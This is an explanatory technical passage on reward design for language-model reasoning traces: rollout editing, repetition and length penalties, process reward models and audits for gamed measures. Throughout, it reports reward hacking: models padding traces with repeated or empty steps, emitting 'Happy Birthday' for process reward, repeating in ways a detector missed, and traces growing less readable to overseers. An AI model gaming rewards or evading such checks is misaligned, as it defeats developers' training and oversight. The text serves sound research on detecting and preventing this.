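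PUMA's detector needed specific training to recognise redundancy. On two of the models, it removed 27.9% of tokens and accuracy rose by 1.3 points. The same embedding model without this training removed 41.7% but lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Comparing each step with all earlier steps, instead of only the previous one, also hurt accuracy. A step can closely resemble a much earlier one and still move the solution forward.

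### Editing traces during training

PUMA shortens the output of an already trained model. Wei and colleagues instead change what the model learns, because GRPO reinforces any repetition in a correct response along with the solution.

This matters more if correct responses tend to contain more repetition, and Wei and colleagues found that they do. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correctness and format, and found that successful responses repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful responses to the same question. Words associated with checking also became more common during training, both after the first correct answer and before it, where the increase may well be useful.

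Their remedy, dynamic rollout editing, makes a shortened copy of a response and trains the model to prefer the copy:

1. The program starts at the first correct statement of the answer. This may fall in the middle of a calculation, so the program adds the words "Final Answer" after each sentence from there on and lets the model finish. The cut goes at the first sentence where the model closes its reasoning with the same correct answer.
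2. The program keeps the trace up to the cut, removes the rest and has the model write its final response again. If the new response is wrong, the program uses an unedited copy instead.
3. The original and the copy join the same GRPO group. A successful edit scores 1, a correct response without an edit scores 0, and a wrong response scores −1.

If all four responses in a group are correct and all four are successfully shortened, the shortened versions get an advantage of +1 and the originals get −1. If only two are correct and both are successfully shortened, the shortened versions get +1.51, their originals +0.30 and the wrong responses −0.90. The originals in the second group are still reinforced, but much less than the shortened versions.

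A negative advantage for the original would also punish the good reasoning before the cut. The method leaves those shared tokens out of the original's update, so any penalty applies only to what follows. It also changes GRPO's clipping, which normally stops an update from raising a token's probability too far at once. The model would rarely have ended its trace at the cut, so the tokens there start with low probabilities, and ordinary clipping would soon stop the update from raising them further. The modified clipping lets them keep rising but gives less protection against overly large updates.

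Wei and colleagues trained three reasoning models on mathematics problems and tested them on three years of AIME problems, graduate-level science questions and programming:

| Training | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Tokens | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Tokens | Qwen3-30B accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 17,407 | 63.6 | 13,609 | 80.8 | 14,572 |
| GRPO | 71.5 | 16,739 | 63.2 | 13,365 | 78.7 | 13,238 |
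| GRPO with length penalty | 70.5 | 17,051 | 62.6 | 13,030 | 79.1 | 13,710 |
| Rollout editing | 72.3 | 12,545 | 63.9 | 10,572 | 79.8 | 10,979 |

Editing shortened the traces by 22–28% compared with the untrained models. Accuracy stayed about the same for the two smaller models and fell by a point for the largest. On a sample of AIME problems, most of the reduction was in text after the first correct answer, as intended. Traces shrank less on programming, by 8–17%.

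These results suggest that the models lost little useful checking, at least on tests like these. But the program uses the correct answer to choose where to cut, and the model won't have that answer when someone uses it. So training could teach the model to stop soon after any answer, and the loss might be larger on a test set where early answers are more often wrong.

Editing can also remove the wrong part of a trace. If a response begins "The train arrives at 14:20" and then works through the addition, the program could cut everything after the first sentence, which already contains the correct answer, and train the model to prefer answers without the working. Lee and colleagues found the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning in 26.6% of ordinary correct traces. Keeping traces informative would require excluding responses that give the answer early, or checking that the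 part before the cut supports the answer.

### Repeated phrases and sentences

A repetition penalty compares a trace with itself, so it also applies before the answer appears. Nie and colleagues needed one because their main reward encouraged padding. They trained small models to answer questions about a passage, and a separate model checked whether each sentence of the trace agreed with the passage. When the final answer was correct, each sentence earned 1 if it agreed and −1 if it didn't.

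A model can score well under this reward by repeatedly paraphrasing the passage. In one training example, the question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model repeatedly wrote who directed which film, adding each time that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned a date for each director once but never compared the two.

To discourage this, a program uses an embedding model to find the earlier sentence most similar to each new one. If their similarity is above 0.9 and the new sentence agrees with the passage, the program treats it as a repeat. The penalty is

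$$R_{\mathrm{inf}} = 0.2 \times L$$

where $L$ is the number of sentences so far, including this one, that repeat the same earlier sentence. If sentences 5, 9 and 12 all repeat sentence 2, their penalties are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which leaves rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Repetition alone can't take a sentence's reward below zero.

Nie and colleagues call this an information gain penalty, but it measures similarity between sentences rather than a change in the probability of the answer.

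#### Counting only repeats of the same sentence

Nie and colleagues let the penalty grow only when several sentences resemble the same earlier one. They chose this over a simpler rule that counts every earlier sentence above the similarity threshold, because many sentences in a long trace about one subject resemble each other, and a useful late sentence could be penalized for each match. When they compared the two rules on responses that had triggered a penalty, the simpler one was harsher on 21% of all the responses and on 71% of those longer than 500 tokens.

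The benefit in their tests was small. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, a judge model rated 80.8% of answers faithful to the passage under their rule and 80.0% under the simpler one, a difference within the variation between runs.

Their rule still has flaws. If each paraphrase is closest to the one just before it, the count restarts every time and the penalty stays at 0.2. The program also compares sentences only with the rest of the trace, so the model can restate each sentence of the passage once without penalty. A trace containing only "The train arrives at 14:20" incurs no penalty, because it has no earlier sentence to repeat. Because the rule relies on similar wording, it might also flag "14:05 plus 15 minutes is 14:20" as a repeat of "13:05 plus 1 hour is 14:05".

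#### Repeated runs of words

A cruder penalty counts repeated n-grams. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be all the n-grams in a trace and $\mathcal{U}$ the distinct ones. When the repeated share exceeds a threshold, the penalty is proportional to it:

$$R_{\mathrm{rep}} = \lambda_{\mathrm{rep}}\left(1-\frac{|\mathcal{U}|}{|\mathcal{G}|}\right)$$

A repetition penalty can be based on the share of three-word runs in a trace that repeat earlier ones. For example, "The train arrives at 14:20. The train arrives at 14:20" has eight three-word runs, of which five are distinct, so the repeated share is 3/8. This penalty applies to every sentence in the trace, including the useful ones, and misses paraphrases.

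It nevertheless made much more difference than the sentence penalty. These are the averages over five question sets for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Answers faithful to the passage | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Without the sentence penalty | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| Without the n-gram penalty | 74.1 | 54.7 |

This is probably because small models often get stuck in literal loops, which Nie and colleagues observed when they removed the n-gram penalty. A developer who trains a small model should probably start with this penalty, since it takes little compute and prevents the worst failures. However, the scores measure the answers, so they don't show whether the remaining reasoning was more informative.

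Nie and colleagues took the n-gram penalty from Yeo and colleagues, who paired it in 2025 with a cosine length reward. This reward changes smoothly from a value $a$ for the shortest responses to a value $b$ at the maximum length $\ell_{\max}$:

$$c(\ell) = b + \tfrac12(a-b)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi \ell}{\ell_{\max}}\right)$$

For correct responses, $a$ is larger than $b$, so shorter ones get a higher reward. For wrong responses, $a$ is smaller than $b$, so longer ones get a smaller penalty. A model that can't solve a problem can therefore reduce its penalty by repeating the same sentence to lengthen its response. The n-gram penalty makes this repetition less rewarding.

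### Length penalties

Most length penalties favour short traces without examining the text at all. Arora and Zanette apply theirs only to correct answers:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\mathrm{mean}(\ell)}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)}\right)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the response's length in tokens, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over only the correct responses to the same question. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response of average length for its question loses half of $\alpha$, even when the question is hard and the average is long. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, any correct response still earns more than a wrong one.

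Suppose three correct responses have 200, 400 and 600 tokens, a fourth response is wrong, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The correct responses receive rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and the wrong one receives 0. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other three, which gives +0.37, +0.30 and +0.23 for the correct responses and −0.90 for the wrong one. Training still reinforces the longest correct response, but less strongly than the shortest.

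After 100 steps of this training, a model with 7 billion parameters used about half as many tokens on GSM8K with similar accuracy. It used 30% fewer on the harder MATH problems, with a 1% loss in accuracy, and 16% fewer on AIME 2024, where it did slightly better. The reduction was largest on the easiest problems, even though the model wasn't told which problems were easy.

Rewarding short responses can discourage informative traces, because the shortest correct response is usually a bare announcement of the answer. If the model can solve the train problem without writing out its working, "The train arrives at 14:20" earns more reward than the three-line derivation. An edit-distance bonus wouldn't fix this, because "Arrival is at twenty past two" is short and has the maximum distance from the answer, so it does well under both rewards.

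#### Side effects

Length penalties can lower accuracy, and they don't always shorten traces. Wei and colleagues tested one from the developers of the Kimi models. Compared with plain GRPO, it made traces slightly longer for two of their three models and slightly shorter for the other. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.0 points for the smaller models and rose by 0.5 for the largest. The models also kept repeating their answers about as often as before, but this is weak evidence about length penalties in general, since a penalty that barely changed length had little chance to reduce repetition. Arora and Zanette's length penalty shortened traces much more.

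Strong pressure towards brevity can do much more damage. Min and colleagues tested instructions that limit the number of words in a trace, which involve no training but create a similar pressure. With one such limit, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking used 55.5% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 54.3%. PUMA removed 28.2% of the same model's tokens, and accuracy was 82.5%. The choice of what to leave out seems to matter at least as much as the amount.

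A length penalty can also change how a model approaches a task. A model counting spelling mistakes in a long document can check every word or skim each paragraph, and skimming produces a much shorter trace. If both methods give the right count on most training examples, the penalty favours skimming. The model may then skim documents where this makes it miss mistakes. Shorter traces may also leave an overseer with less reasoning to read, which accuracy tests don't measure.

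### Requiring the answer in the trace

Some developers want the trace to repeat the answer. *From Large to Super-Tiny* (2025) describes a digital assistant that reads a request and chooses a function to call, such as an encyclopedia search. During reinforcement learning, the model tended to guess the function directly, and its trace was unrelated to its choice. In one example, the model wrote in its trace that a user who mentioned New York may want to hear the song "Welcome to New York", but then called the encyclopedia.

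The developers also required that the trace name the chosen function at least once and that the last function it names be the one in the answer. A response that breaks either rule scores −2, the same as a response with no answer. Among responses that follow both rules, correct ones score 2 and most wrong ones score between −1.5 and −1.2. A correct choice with a mismatched trace therefore scores lower than a wrong choice with a matching one.

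*From Large to Super-Tiny* reports that the requirement effectively resolved the guessing. In the revised example, the model writes in its trace that the user may want facts about New York from the encyclopedia function, and its answer calls that function. The trace and the answer now agree, but the trace contains no reason for choosing the encyclopedia over the song. A model could still guess first and then write its guess into the trace.

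A rule that compares the end of the trace with the answer does catch a failure that penalties for copying miss. One of Yu and colleagues' models computed three intermediate values and then gave an answer that didn't match the last of them. The rule would reject that response, while an edit-distance bonus would tend to reward the mismatch.

A program can serve both aims by first checking that the trace ends with the same answer as the response, then deleting that closing statement and scoring the rest. Yu and colleagues similarly delete the answer before they measure sufficiency.

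## Scoring each step with a process reward model

A process reward model scores the latest reasoning step, usually from 0 to 1, given the question and the steps so far. Unlike a penalty for copying or length, it lets a developer reward good steps whatever their wording. But most of these models score whether a step is correct, and a restated step is usually correct, so it can still score high.

### Labels for steps

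A process reward model learns from solutions in which each step has a label. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators judged whether each step was correct. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a new output layer that produces a score, trained that layer alone, and then trained the whole model.

Because human labels are expensive, many developers instead estimate whether a step is correct by having a model continue the solution from that step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics question. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight continuations from each step, and labeled the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

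This rule can mark a wrong step as correct. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1-0.8^8$, or about 83%. The label also depends on which model writes the continuations, because a stronger model can recover from worse steps.

### Correctness and progress

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a process reward model as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct". But a restated step is correct without being useful, so the choice of target matters. Suppose a model solves the train problem in half its attempts, and its continuations succeed at these rates after each step:

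| Step | Correct | Success rate afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 75 minutes is 1 hour 15 minutes. | Yes | 80% | +30 points |
| 2. So the journey takes an hour and a quarter. | Yes | 80% | 0 |
| 3. 13:05 plus 1 hour 15 minutes is 14:20. | Yes | 100% | +20 points |

The second step gets full marks for correctness but none for progress. Gao and colleagues' labels measure correctness even though they come from continuations, because they record only whether success is still possible after a step, not whether the step made success more likely.

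The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists PUM, a method that trains a scoring model on the gain from each unfinished solution. A progress score, like probability gain, would give a lucky guess as much credit as the full working.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in a trace, so three steps that each score 0.9 total 2.7. If the model then repeats a true step five times, and each repeat also scores 0.9, the total rises to 7.2, although the solution is no better.

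Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $s_k$ and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k-\eta,\,0)$$

Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps lose reward, so the model can't profit from adding steps.

The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}s_k-s_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ s_k & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

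Delta subtracts the later step's score from the earlier step's, the reverse of a progress reward. The last of the $K$ steps gets no process reward because the outcome reward already covers it. When the process rewards are summed, the later scores cancel, so the total is the first step's score, however long the trace is. From any step before the last, the remaining process rewards add up to that step's own score, so nothing the model writes later can increase them.

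Cheng and colleagues use the minimum over the steps instead of the sum, and the textbook defines a step's reward as the logarithm of its score. The table applies each rule to the example:

| Rule | Three steps | With five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 7.20 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Clip, threshold 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clip, threshold 0.95 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
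| Sum of logarithms | −0.32 | −0.84 |

Most of the alternatives give no reward for repetition but don't penalise it. The methods in the last two rows do penalise it, but they apply the same penalty to any other step that scores 0.9, including the one that solves the problem.

When a solution's reward is its average step score, a model can raise it by repeating easy steps, unless all the steps score the same. If a hard step scores 0.6 and two easy ones score 0.9, the average is 0.80, and adding five repeats of the easy steps raises it to 0.86. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of gaming with a reward that weighted the average step score at 40% and the verdict on the solution at 60%. Models learned to split simple operations into many small steps. One problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with basic additions spread over several calculations.

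### Clip and Delta in training

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics questions with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that preceded GRPO. They added the process rewards to an outcome reward and measured greedy accuracy on MATH:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9 |
| Outcome only | 30.6 |
| Outcome and raw step scores | 11.2 |
| Outcome and Clip | 30.3 |
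| Outcome and Delta | 30.7 |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

The figure for raw step scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell further after that. Standardising the step scores only delayed the collapse, and accuracy fell from 29.7 after two passes to 12.4 after five.

In one trace, a model asked for the tenth term of a number sequence wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" as separate steps but never carried them out. These steps scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Later steps were single words or emoji, such as "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The process reward model gave these later steps low scores, but any positive score still added to the total, which reached 146.42.

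Gao and colleagues also inserted repeated or nonsensical steps into correct solutions. The padded versions scored higher under the raw sum, even with a fixed penalty for each step. A fixed penalty fails whenever it is smaller than the score of the repeated step. For example, a step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.6 to the total after a penalty of 0.3. Clip and Delta both limited the reward from padding.

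Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, combining Clip and Delta with the outcome reward beat the outcome reward alone on nearly every measure. But the gain in the table is less than one point, so the main benefit was avoiding the damage from raw scores. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the remaining steps became more informative.

### Min-form credit assignment

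Process reward models were already useful for choosing among finished solutions. From 1,024 attempts at each MATH question, Cheng and colleagues' model picked a correct solution 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. Developers often rank solutions by their worst step when selecting this way, and Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to training in a method called PURE.

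Under PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice, the program approximates this by giving low scores much more weight:

$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\,r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward. At $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, padding still has a small effect. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the weighted total is 0.51, and adding five more steps at 0.9 raises it to 0.55. The same five steps would raise the unweighted sum from 2.3 to 6.8.

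One training example shows why the sum is harmful. The trace had three steps of general thinking, then six steps that attempted a solution, some of them wrong. Under the sum, the thinking steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all the solution steps had negative returns. Training would teach the model to think about the problem without solving it. Under PURE, all nine returns were negative, and the lowest was at the first wrong step.

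Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five tests had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With PURE, the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were much better:

| Reward | Average of five tests | AMC 2023 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
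| Outcome only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Process only | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Process, with outcome rewards on a tenth of problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

Almost all of the combined reward's advantage comes from AMC 2023, a mathematics competition. On the other tests, all three rewards did about equally well. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show any later collapse. Speed is stronger evidence for PURE, since training with process rewards reached the same MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% of the steps.

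When the model was trained on process rewards alone, the process reward rose at step 270 while correctness fell sharply. The model had learned to write irrelevant responses such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that no solution will follow. Using outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

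A different baseline caused the opposite of padding. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average process reward per step, longer traces lost more reward, so the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step, which left the process reward model only that step to score.

Combining process and outcome rewards also failed to prevent repetition. In a run with doubled process rewards, some correct responses became long and highly repetitive at step 361, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving zero reward to correct responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. They note that the process reward model could have detected such patterns only if its training data had included them.

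### Conditional reward modelling

*Linking Process to Outcome* changes what the score means. Its reward model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole trace stays on course is

$$S(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

and the reward for a step is

$$r_t=\log\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

The rewards add up to $\log S(T)$. Training the reward model raises $S(T)$ for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones, which also teach the model to locate the first wrong step.

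No step can receive a positive reward, so a model can't accumulate reward by repeating itself. A repeated step with a 10% risk of error receives about −0.11, and one with no risk receives zero. Although the paper describes this reward as measuring progress, a step that solves the problem also receives at most zero, because $S$ can only stay the same or fall as the trace grows.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 mathematics problems without checking final answers. Under a conventional process reward model and another that learns to rank steps, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and a count of repeated word runs approached its maximum. Conditional rewards avoided this pattern:

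| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional process reward | 71.6 | 10.0 |
| Step ranking | 72.0 | 13.3 |
| PURE | 76.0 | 26.6 |
| Conditional reward | 77.8 | 43.3 |
| Outcome only, for comparison | 76.2 | 30.0 |

The AIME result is striking, but it comes from only 30 problems, and adding outcome rewards to the conditional rewards lowered the score to 33.3. The comparison with conventional process rewards is more convincing because the gap appears on both tests. The repetition count could still have missed paraphrased restatement.

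### Judges that look for loops

A developer can also have a general language model judge the trace, with instructions that mention repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model wrote the same critique over and over, which raised the process reward while the outcome reward fell, so the developers told the judge to check first for repeated arguments.

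Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues used an explicit loop penalty in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which asks how many integer pairs satisfy an equation (the answer is 117). A 32-billion-parameter judge checked each trace for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The increasing values discourage the model from stopping after the easy steps.

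A trace with a correct answer earned 1.0 regardless of which milestones it reached. If the answer was wrong and the judge found circular reasoning, the trace lost 0.3, though its total couldn't fall below zero. A trace that reached the first three milestones, then reasoned in circles and gave a wrong answer, would therefore drop from 0.20 to 0.

The milestones limit repetition because each one counts only once. The loop penalty also lowers the reward for loops in traces that end in a wrong answer, and a judge can recognise a loop even when the wording changes. But the penalty doesn't apply to correct answers, so a trace that restates "117" ten times earns the full 1.0. The penalty also wouldn't distinguish the derivation from the bare announcement in the train problem.

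After training, the model solved the problem in 92.2% of 128 attempts, compared with 10.2% when trained on correctness alone. This shows that partial credit can help a model find a solution it rarely reaches by chance. How much the penalty contributed is unclear, because Clay and colleagues didn't test the reward without it. The milestones were specific to one problem, and writing them for thousands of problems would take a lot of work.

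### Consistency rewards

Judging is easier if the judge checks only whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on multiple-choice questions from Chinese law exams and found that this check was needed. Under an outcome reward, accuracy rose, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer also rose, from 7% to 31%. In some responses, the model rejected every option and then chose one.

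In their method, a 7-billion-parameter judge reads only the reasoning and lists the answer options that the reasoning supports. The response incurs a penalty if these don't match the final answer or the judge can't find a clear verdict. The judge needs little knowledge of law or medicine to do this. The same model was a much less useful source of reward when it had to look for any error in the reasoning instead.

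Averaged over legal and medical questions, the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Training | Correct answer | Consistent reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 61.1 | 75.3 | 51.4 |
| Full method | 61.3 | 91.8 | 58.9 |

The method made the reasoning more consistent but did not make the answers more accurate. Experts rated 50 responses in each field on a five-point scale and gave its responses slightly higher marks for correctness (3.5 against 3.3) and readability (3.2 against 3.1). Each training step took about 3.5 minutes instead of 2.

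Rewarding consistency alone does not discourage restatement, since a trace that says only "Option B is correct" is consistent with the answer B. Lin and colleagues guard against such traces with a short first stage that uses 500 questions and rewards the model for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not it answers correctly. When they left this stage out, the traces became much shorter and more superficial, probably because simple statements are the safest way to satisfy the judge. The first stage still can't guarantee that the model gives reasons, since "A is wrong, B is correct, C is wrong" also discusses each option.

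The judge also has to be capable enough to detect inconsistencies. The 7-billion-parameter judge found 94% of the inconsistencies that a much larger model identified, while a 1.5-billion-parameter judge found 40%. Training with the smaller judge produced poorer reasoning.

### Edit distance to a corrected solution

Edit distance can also be used to reward closeness to a good text instead of distance from a copied one. Clay and colleagues tested this by training models to produce a particular film quotation. The reward was 1 minus the normalised edit distance from the quotation, so partly correct attempts received partial reward. Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation 0.5% of the time before training, 48.8% after training with this reward, and 10.0% after training with a reward for exact matches only. For a model that already produced the quotation fairly often, the exact-match reward worked better,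 probably because the edit-distance reward gave a near miss almost as much as a perfect copy.

A reasoning problem has many good solutions, so closeness to one reference would penalise valid alternatives. RLMEC, a 2024 method whose name refers to a minimum editing constraint, compares the model's own solution with a minimally corrected version. The differences show which tokens deserve blame. Consider the wrong trace from the first GRPO example:

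| Original | Minimal correction |
|---|---|
| 75 minutes is 1 hour 15 minutes. | 75 minutes is 1 hour 15 minutes. |
| 13:05 plus 1 hour is 14:05. | 13:05 plus 1 hour is 14:05. |
| 14:05 plus 15 minutes is 14:25. | 14:05 plus 15 minutes is 14:20. |

A single substitution corrects the error, so a token-level reward can penalise only "14:25", whereas ordinary GRPO gave every token the same negative advantage.

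A minimal correction doesn't remove restatement, because a true sentence needs no correction. It would leave "The train arrives at 14:20. So the arrival time is 14:20" unchanged. A developer could instead ask for the shortest version that still justifies the answer and treat the deleted words as restatement. This would resemble Wei and colleagues' rollout editing, but it could also remove repetition that comes before the answer. The result would depend heavily on the rewriting model, which might delete a useful check or a step that a reader needs.

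### Choosing between process scores and probability gain

Process reward models and probability-gain rewards both score individual steps, but only process reward models need labelled steps before training begins. If each of Gao and colleagues' 16 solutions had ten steps, labelling them would take 1,280 continuations per question. Once trained, a process reward model can score new traces without reference answers, which is how PURE could use about 7,200 problems that had none. Probability gain requires a reference answer to every question and an extra scoring pass for every step.

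The two also fail differently as training proceeds. A process reward model learns from a fixed set of solutions, while the model it scores keeps changing. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the reward model must then extrapolate to text increasingly unlike its training data, and that small changes in wording can alter its scores. This may be why one-word steps and birthday greetings could earn reward. Cheng and colleagues suggest retraining the process reward model as the other model changes, which requires new labels.

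Probability gain is measured against a fixed reference answer, but a model that scores its own traces can come to favour reasoning that only it can follow.

Probability gain is a better target for reducing restatement than a correctness score, because a repeated step earns nothing. A correctness score gives that step the full score, and Clip, Delta and PURE only stop those scores from accumulating. Probability gain with an outcome reward is therefore the more natural choice when reliable reference answers exist. A process reward model makes more sense when few questions have reference answers, preferably with outcome rewards on those that do.

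A process reward model can also compensate for a weakness of probability gain, which rewards an invalid step if it makes the right answer more likely. "Trains usually arrive at twenty past, so it gets in at 14:20" would earn a large gain, but an accurate process reward model would give it a low correctness score. A developer could reward the gain only when the step's correctness score exceeds a threshold. Neither restated steps nor invalid ones would then earn a reward. The process reward model's drift would still affect the combined reward, so the developer would need to check the threshold against fresh human labels during training.

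## Checking whether training produced informative reasoning or a gamed measure

A model can raise any of the rewards described so far without writing a more informative trace, so the developer also needs an audit based on other measurements to tell whether training worked. The quick checks can run throughout training, and the slower ones can run on a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the run.

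### Keep one measure out of the reward

The audit begins before training, when the developer chooses a measure to leave out of the reward. If the reward is probability gain, the held-out measure could be sufficiency (SR). The two measures should have different weaknesses. An n-gram score is a poor check on an edit-distance bonus, for example, because the same paraphrase satisfies both. Yu and colleagues chose a better pairing when they rewarded CIR or SR and used SR− only for measurement.

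A held-out measure can still influence training indirectly. A developer who tries ten settings and keeps the one with the best held-out score has selected for that score, and needs a different measure, not used in the selection, for the final comparison. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can accidentally put pressure on properties they meant to hold out in many ways, and that their evaluations can then badly mislead them.

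If the main concern is oversight, the held-out measure can be a monitorability test. In April 2026, OpenAI released datasets and reference code from its monitorability evaluations. These tests don't measure restatement, so a trace could score well on them and still repeatedly restate the question.

### Plot both measures during training

If the rewarded measure and the held-out one rise together, the traces have probably improved. If only the rewarded measure rises, the model is probably gaming the reward, and the point where the two measures diverge shows which checkpoints to inspect. For example, Cheng and colleagues' process reward rose at step 270 while correctness fell sharply.

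The plot also needs a control run that uses the same starting model and data but rewards only the outcome, because the held-out measure may change even when the trace is not rewarded. Running several random seeds for each reward would show how much the curves vary by chance.

Differences in accuracy can confound the comparison, since a more accurate model may write clearer traces for that reason alone. Sullivan and Koller (2026) controlled for this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* by comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy. They trained each of three small base models on GSM8K in two ways, with RLVR and by imitating worked solutions, using five seeds for each. To measure readability, they cut each trace at ten points and had three other models guess its final answer without seeing the question.

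At matched accuracy, the other models followed Llama's and Gemma's RLVR traces less well than their imitation traces, but followed both kinds of Qwen trace about equally well. Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to find new behaviour. This is plausible, but three models and one dataset are not enough to establish it.

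In a further test, models trained from the same base with different seeds read each other's traces. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR models were worse at reading these traces than the imitation-trained ones, which suggests that each run had developed its own habits of expression. An auditor should therefore choose readers from other model families rather than rely on another model trained from the same base.

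### Swap in a trace from another question

The next test replaces the model's reasoning trace with one written for a different question and measures how much the probability of its original answer drops. A large drop means the answer depends on the trace's content. If the probability barely changes, the model either could produce the answer without a trace or used the extra tokens for computation that it didn't write out.

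The replacement should be about as long as the original, so that the model has about as many tokens to compute with. Sullivan and Koller sorted 128 traces into ten groups by length and replaced each trace in turn with five others from its group. In one RLVR run for each model, the swap lowered the average probability of the answer by 0.69 for Llama, 0.34 for Gemma and 0.90 for Qwen. For one imitation-trained Gemma model, the drop was only 0.05, so its traces had almost no influence on its answers.

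Sullivan and Koller conclude that the models weren't just using the trace as room for hidden computation. That is reasonable for the runs with large drops after the swap, but a large drop doesn't show that the reasoning is informative. The replacement trace usually leads to its own answer, so a model that only copies the last number it reads would also show a large drop. Deleting the final answers from both traces before the swap would help separate copying from reasoning.

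### Substitute filler or a one-sentence summary

A trace from another question can mislead the model, so the auditor should also try neutral filler of the same length. Another test is to replace the trace with a one-sentence summary that leaves out the answer, such as "Convert the 75 minutes to hours and minutes and add them to 13:05." If the summary works as well as the full trace, the rest of the trace wasn't helping the model on that question.

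The pattern across these substitutes is more informative than any one result. The table shows made-up probabilities of 14:20 for four models that all answer the train problem correctly:

| What the model does | Own trace | No trace | Another question's trace | Filler | Summary without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its written working | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Knows the answer beforehand | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
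| Computes silently while writing | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Guesses in the trace, then copies the guess | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the summary distinguishes a model that uses its reasoning from one that copies a guess. If the reasoning only states the answer, its summary is empty once the answer is removed.

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, ran the most thorough test of this kind, on models that write a passage of reasoning before they draw an image. The prompts described an object without naming it, such as "a bird embodying French heritage". The researchers kept the image generator and random seeds fixed, replaced the passage, and had a judge model score the images from 0 to 2. For BAGEL, a 7-billion-parameter model, the changes from a baseline of 0.87 were:

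| Passage given to the image generator | Average words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Filler about photography | 139 | −0.05 |
| The model's own reasoning | 131 | +0.40 |
| A name from another model | 8 | +0.18 |
| One sentence from another model | 30 | +0.34 |
| The benchmark's own description | 37 | +0.64 |

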